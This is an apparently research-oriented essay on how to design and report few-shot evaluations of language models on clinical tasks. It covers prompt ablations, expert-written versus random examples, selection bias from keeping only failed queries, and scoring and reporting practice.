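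The models' ranking on MedQA carries over to the real cases much less well. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two accuracies is about zero. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA and first on the real cases. Seven models from before 2025 can't establish whether rankings carry over in general, but a hospital that had chosen among these seven by MedQA score would not have picked the one that did best on the real cases.

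Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, works on putting numbers to such checks. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models, and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. The simplest model of this is

x = L × f + e

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its underlying abilities, L the strength with which each score depends on each ability, and e error. With language models, the main "ability" that this method extracts tends to be a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns therefore builds size into the equations, and the resulting abilities predict scores on new benchmarks better than earlier methods did.

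Nobody seems to have applied this to the few-shot gain. If the gain measures in-context learning, the models that gain most on one clinical labelling task should also gain most on another, even among models of similar size. MedGemma's uneven gains across tasks suggest this may not hold, although the tasks are very different. A gain is also the difference between two noisy scores, so chance alone could make the correlation between tasks look weak.

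### Seven prompts for the same queries

Researchers can't tell what caused a few-shot gain from the gain alone. To find out, they can give a model the same queries with several prompts, changing one thing in the prompt at a time.

| Prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | – | – |
| Format instructions | Question alone | The format effect |
| Format instructions and answer list | Format instructions | The value of knowing the possible answers |
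| Random same-task examples | Answer list | What ordinary examples add |
| Retrieved examples | Random examples | Similarity to the query, including any copied answers |
| Expert-authored examples | Random examples | The clinicians' contribution |
| Expert examples with shuffled answers | Expert-authored examples | Whether it matters which answer goes with which case |

Every prompt with examples keeps the format instructions and the answer list, so the random-example prompt differs from the answer-list prompt only by the added examples.

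The order of the answer list also needs care. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 sorted online posts into five categories, each described in the instructions. The average F1 over the categories was 56 when the correct category's description came first, and between 29 and 34 when it came in any of the other four positions. Putting the right answer at the top of the list would therefore make the model's performance seem much better. Researchers should use one fixed order or shuffle the list without regard to the answer.

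If a dataset mixes many tasks, testing an extra prompt with examples drawn at random from the whole dataset would show how much random selection loses by including irrelevant tasks. The first view depends on that loss, which can't be measured using only random examples from the same task.

Random and expert examples should match in number, length and how fully they explain the answer. They did not match in the fertility study by Liu and colleagues. In their abstract, they conclude that the random examples brought no significant improvement, but in their results two of the three ratings rose significantly, for clarity and for use of the patient's information. To separate the effect of the choice of cases from that of the quality of the reasoning, they would have needed two more prompts, one with random cases and thorough reasoning and one with chosen cases and short reasoning.

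The shuffled version applies Min and colleagues' random-label test to the clinicians' examples. It keeps the same texts, images and set of answers but shuffles which answer goes with which case. With two possible answers, about half should stay correct, because swapping all of them would make this a flipped-label test. Both versions have to leave out explanations, because an explanation that describes a collapsed lung would not fit an image of a healthy one.

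### A worked case

Suppose a hospital tests a model on sorting referral letters, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | – |
| Format instructions | 48 | +8 |
| Format instructions and answer list | 55 | +7 |
| Random same-task examples | 54 | −1 |
| Expert-authored examples | 63 | +9 |

The raw gain from the clinicians' examples is 23 points, but 15 of those points come from two additions that need no examples. The clinicians' examples score 9 points higher than random ones and 8 points higher than the plain answer list.

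A conventional test with only the first and fourth prompts would have shown a 14-point gain from random examples. But the model did slightly worse with those examples than with a properly worded zero-shot prompt. Each of the three views is right about part of this result. Most of the raw gain comes from format and answer cues, ordinary examples add nothing, and random selection hides a real benefit of better examples.

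The shuffled version would show where the 9 points come from. If shuffling lowered the score from 63 to 54, the model must have been using the link between cases and answers. If the score fell only to 61, most of the advantage must have another source, perhaps that expert sets contain the query's answer more often than random ones do. If it fell to 45, well below the score with the answer list alone, the wrong answers must have lowered the score themselves, so the full 18-point drop would overstate what the model had learned from the correct answers.

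Retrieved examples might also reach 63. The hospital could then save its clinicians the work, as long as a program that just repeats the nearest example's answer scores much lower.

The points credited to the format instructions and to the answer list depend on which is added first. A list of permitted answers already conveys much of the format, so if the list had come first, it might have added 13 points and the format instructions only 2, for the same total of 15. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) note the same limitation in their own stepwise comparison in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Reliably detecting the 9-point difference takes about 280 queries if 30% of the answers change.

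### Writing the examples

Before writing any examples, a clinician should write the rule they will teach as a sentence, such as "a new headache after the age of 50 is urgent". A colleague who sees only the finished examples should be able to work out the rule. If the colleague can't, a low score may be due to the examples rather than the model. The clinician can also give the model the sentence without examples, to test whether stating the rule is enough.

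The set should cover every possible answer. Pairs of cases that differ in one respect are especially useful, for example two patients with the same new headache, one aged 35 and the other 70. If a task has too many answers to cover, as in clinical coding, the test report should state which are missing and give separate scores for queries with covered and uncovered answers.

Each answer should appear equally often among the examples and in varying positions, so that the last example's answer doesn't usually match the query's. Questions taken from ordinary exams may not be balanced. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, a set of 12,751 questions from Spanish healthcare exams, found that the correct option is slightly less likely to come first or last, because examiners tend to avoid the ends. Balanced examples don't show how common each answer is in practice,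 so if the clinic knows that 80% of its letters are routine, it can put this in the instructions for every prompt.

Different clinicians should write the examples and the queries, so that the examples don't give away the answer as often as SMMILE's do. It is safest to have someone who has not seen the test queries write one set of examples for each task. If the study needs separate examples for each query, the person writing them can see the question but not the image or the answer. For instance, a clinician who sees only "Is there anisocoria?" can write a good set that includes both equal and unequal pupils.

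The examples must be final before anyone sees the model's answers to the test queries. Otherwise, someone could try several sets and keep the best. The best of five equally good sets will score about 1.16 standard deviations above their average through luck alone. Given the spread that Zou and colleagues measured between random sets, this luck would add about 2 points for DeepSeek-v3 and 6 for Qwen3-8B. Clinicians can still try out draft examples on a separate group of queries.

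Clinicians' explanations need their own comparison, because they may not suit the model. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models on common-sense questions, using randomly chosen examples with explanations. The models scored 3 points lower on average when people had written the explanations than when GPT-4o-mini had. Nori and colleagues found a loss of similar size with clinicians' reasoning on MedQA. A study that always pairs expert cases with expert explanations could therefore underestimate how much the cases help.

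### Why not to keep only the failures

Keeping only the queries that a model gets wrong lowers the zero-shot score and inflates the few-shot gain, even if the examples are useless. Test designers may filter this way because hard queries leave more room for improvement.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 candidate queries. It has a 90% chance of answering each of 300 easy ones correctly, a 50% chance on 400 middling ones and a 10% chance on 300 hard ones. It will get about 500 right. The other 500, which the researchers keep, consist of about 30 easy, 200 middling and 270 hard queries. The model's score on these is zero, because that is how the researchers chose them. But many of the failures were bad luck. If the model tries again with the same chances, its expected score is

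Σ p × (1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a right answer and the sums run over all 1,000 candidates. This comes to 154 right answers out of 500, or 31%. A researcher who had added five pointless examples before the second attempt might report a gain of 31 points.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time. Repeating the zero-shot test solves the problem only if the model's answers vary from run to run. Many researchers set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so it mostly repeats its failures when the prompt is the same. But any change to the prompt, even a useless one, can turn some of the failures on borderline queries into correct answers.

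The distortion mainly affects comparisons with the prompt that selected the queries. Random and expert examples both give the model another attempt at those queries, so the difference between their scores is much more reliable than either gain over zero-shot. Letting clinicians judge which queries are hard is better still, as is filtering with one model and leaving it and its close relatives out of the test. SMMILE's contributors could check their queries on GPT-4V, which may have added to GPT-4o's large gain. Even with a fair filter, a hospital can't use the gain on hard queries to predict the gain on its usual mix of patients.

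### Drawing from a pool that experts chose

Expert selection and random draws can be combined. Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* for the five-category task, which sorts Korean posts related to suicide into illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated. Medical experts labelled 452 posts and chose 10 representative ones from each category. These 50 posts formed the pool of examples, and the other 402 were the test set. The researchers drew one to five examples per category from the pool, repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which produced different draws, and averaged the results.

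The preprint, *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, gives the exact scores. The last column below is a calculation from its F1 and recall figures.

| Model | Examples | Average F1 | Illegal posts found | "Illegal" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 35.8 | 58.8% | about 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | 38.3 | 73.4% | about 39% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 57.4 | 62.4% | about 67% |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 58.1 | 74.5% | about 60% |

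Park and colleagues' claim that examples significantly improved detection is only partly true for GPT-4. Its average F1 rose by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either score. With examples, it found about 41 of the 55 illegal posts instead of 34, but more of its "illegal" labels were wrong. The balanced examples may have led it to choose that category too often, since illegal posts were 20% of the examples and 14% of the test set. The extra false alarms may still be acceptable, because human moderators would check each label and a missed post is more dangerous than a false alarm. With examples, GPT-3.5 found more illegal posts and was wrong less often when it labeled a post illegal.

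On an English translation of the posts, adding examples helped the small open models far more than it helped GPT-4. Vicuna's average F1 rose from 6.9 to 31.8 and Zephyr's from 21.0 to 37.5, while GPT-4's rose from 46.4 to 52.6. Without examples, the small models had trouble following the long instructions. All of these models date from 2023.

Written descriptions helped GPT-3.5 much more than examples did. Its average F1 was 18.9 when the prompt only named the five categories and 35.8 when it also described them and their 25 subcategories, a gain of about 17 points. Adding 25 examples raised it by 2.5 points. Comparing the examples with a prompt that only named the categories could have made much of the gain from the descriptions look like an effect of the examples.

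The study can't show whether the experts' choices mattered, because they chose all the examples. Some of these experts also labelled the test posts, so the labels and examples may reflect the same habits. Both problems could be addressed with little extra work. The researchers could set aside another 50 posts at random, 10 per category, and compare 20 draws from that pool with 20 from the experts' pool. A second panel could choose a third pool.

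### Scoring and reporting

The test should use the same parser (the script that extracts the answer from a reply) for every prompt and report the share of replies the parser can't read. Correa-Guillén and colleagues did both. They tested four open models in English and Spanish, asking for the same short answer format with and without three fixed examples. The examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.35 points. Mixtral's accuracy in English fell by 0.8 points, while its share of unanswered questions rose from 2.0% to 4.6%. If unanswered questions count as wrong, that increase is more than enough to explain the loss.

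Changing the scoring method can have a much larger effect than changing the examples. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% in English when it wrote the number of its chosen option. When the researchers instead scored each option separately and took the one whose text the model gave the highest probability, it scored 54.2%.

For free-text answers, clinicians should mark a sample from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced it. A single sample pooled across prompts could miss a model judge that is lenient only toward answers that imitate the examples. Researchers should also check beforehand whether the judge's marks separate good answers from mediocre ones. In the fertility study, GPT-4o as judge gave the reasoning from random examples 4 out of 5 for clarity in all 200 cases, and no statistical test can find a difference among identical marks. The study's physicians had practised by scoring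 ten cases together, and a model judge needs at least as much checking.

Researchers should publish every prompt in full, including the order of the examples, along with the model's reply, so that others can see which answers changed. They should also report the score for every draw of examples, because an average can hide large differences between draws. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that GLM-4-flash averaged 69.6% over five random draws on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Qwen-turbo's standard deviation on the same test was 0.4 points, so a single draw would have estimated its average well but could have been far off for GLM-4-flash.

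Raman and colleagues propose a standard form, the BenchmarkCard, on which a benchmark's makers record who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, and whether the test treats the model's output as the final decision. The makers of a few-shot benchmark could also record who wrote the examples and whether those writers had seen the queries or their answers.

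### What it would cost

Clinicians' time is the main expense. SMMILE has 3.65 examples per query, so a benchmark of 1,000 queries in the same style would need 3,650 examples. At an assumed 15 minutes each, that is more than 900 hours of work. Six examples for each of 20 tasks would take 30 hours at the same rate. Marking free-text answers adds to the work, but marking a sample of 100 answers from each of the seven prompts would take a tenth as long as marking all 7,000.

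Running the model takes few resources by comparison, so there is little reason to limit the number of random draws. A team that can't run all seven prompts should keep the answer list, the random examples and the expert examples. The prompt with only the question is the least useful, even though it is the usual baseline.

Park and colleagues deliberately kept their dataset small because reading such posts is distressing, even for professionals. In a field like this, it is kinder to draw many sets of examples from one small pool than to assemble a new set for every query.

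### Whether the zero-shot score is the one that matters

One could object that a few-shot test measures something patients and doctors will never encounter, because someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain doesn't first paste in six cases a cardiologist has solved. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,756 clinical cases, tests every model zero-shot for a related reason, to measure its clinical ability "without task-specific learning".

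The objection is largely right for a public chatbot, because a high score with expert examples would be little evidence of its safety. The objection is weaker for a hospital that uses a model to sort letters or label records. The hospital writes the prompt once and uses it thousands of times, so a day spent on good examples could be worthwhile. In the worked case, the hospital is choosing between 55 and 63, and neither the 40 nor the raw gain of 23 should affect its decision.

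The zero-shot score may also be a poor guide to real use. Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which members of the public used language models to identify a patient's condition. The models identified it in 95% of cases when given a doctor's complete description, 83% when given questions in patients' own words, and 64% in a conversation of several turns. Only 34% of real users identified the condition themselves with a model's help, no better than people without one. The size of each drop may differ elsewhere, but these drops are much larger than most differences between ways of choosing examples. A developer of a public chatbot would learn more from a test with real users than from another set of expert examples.
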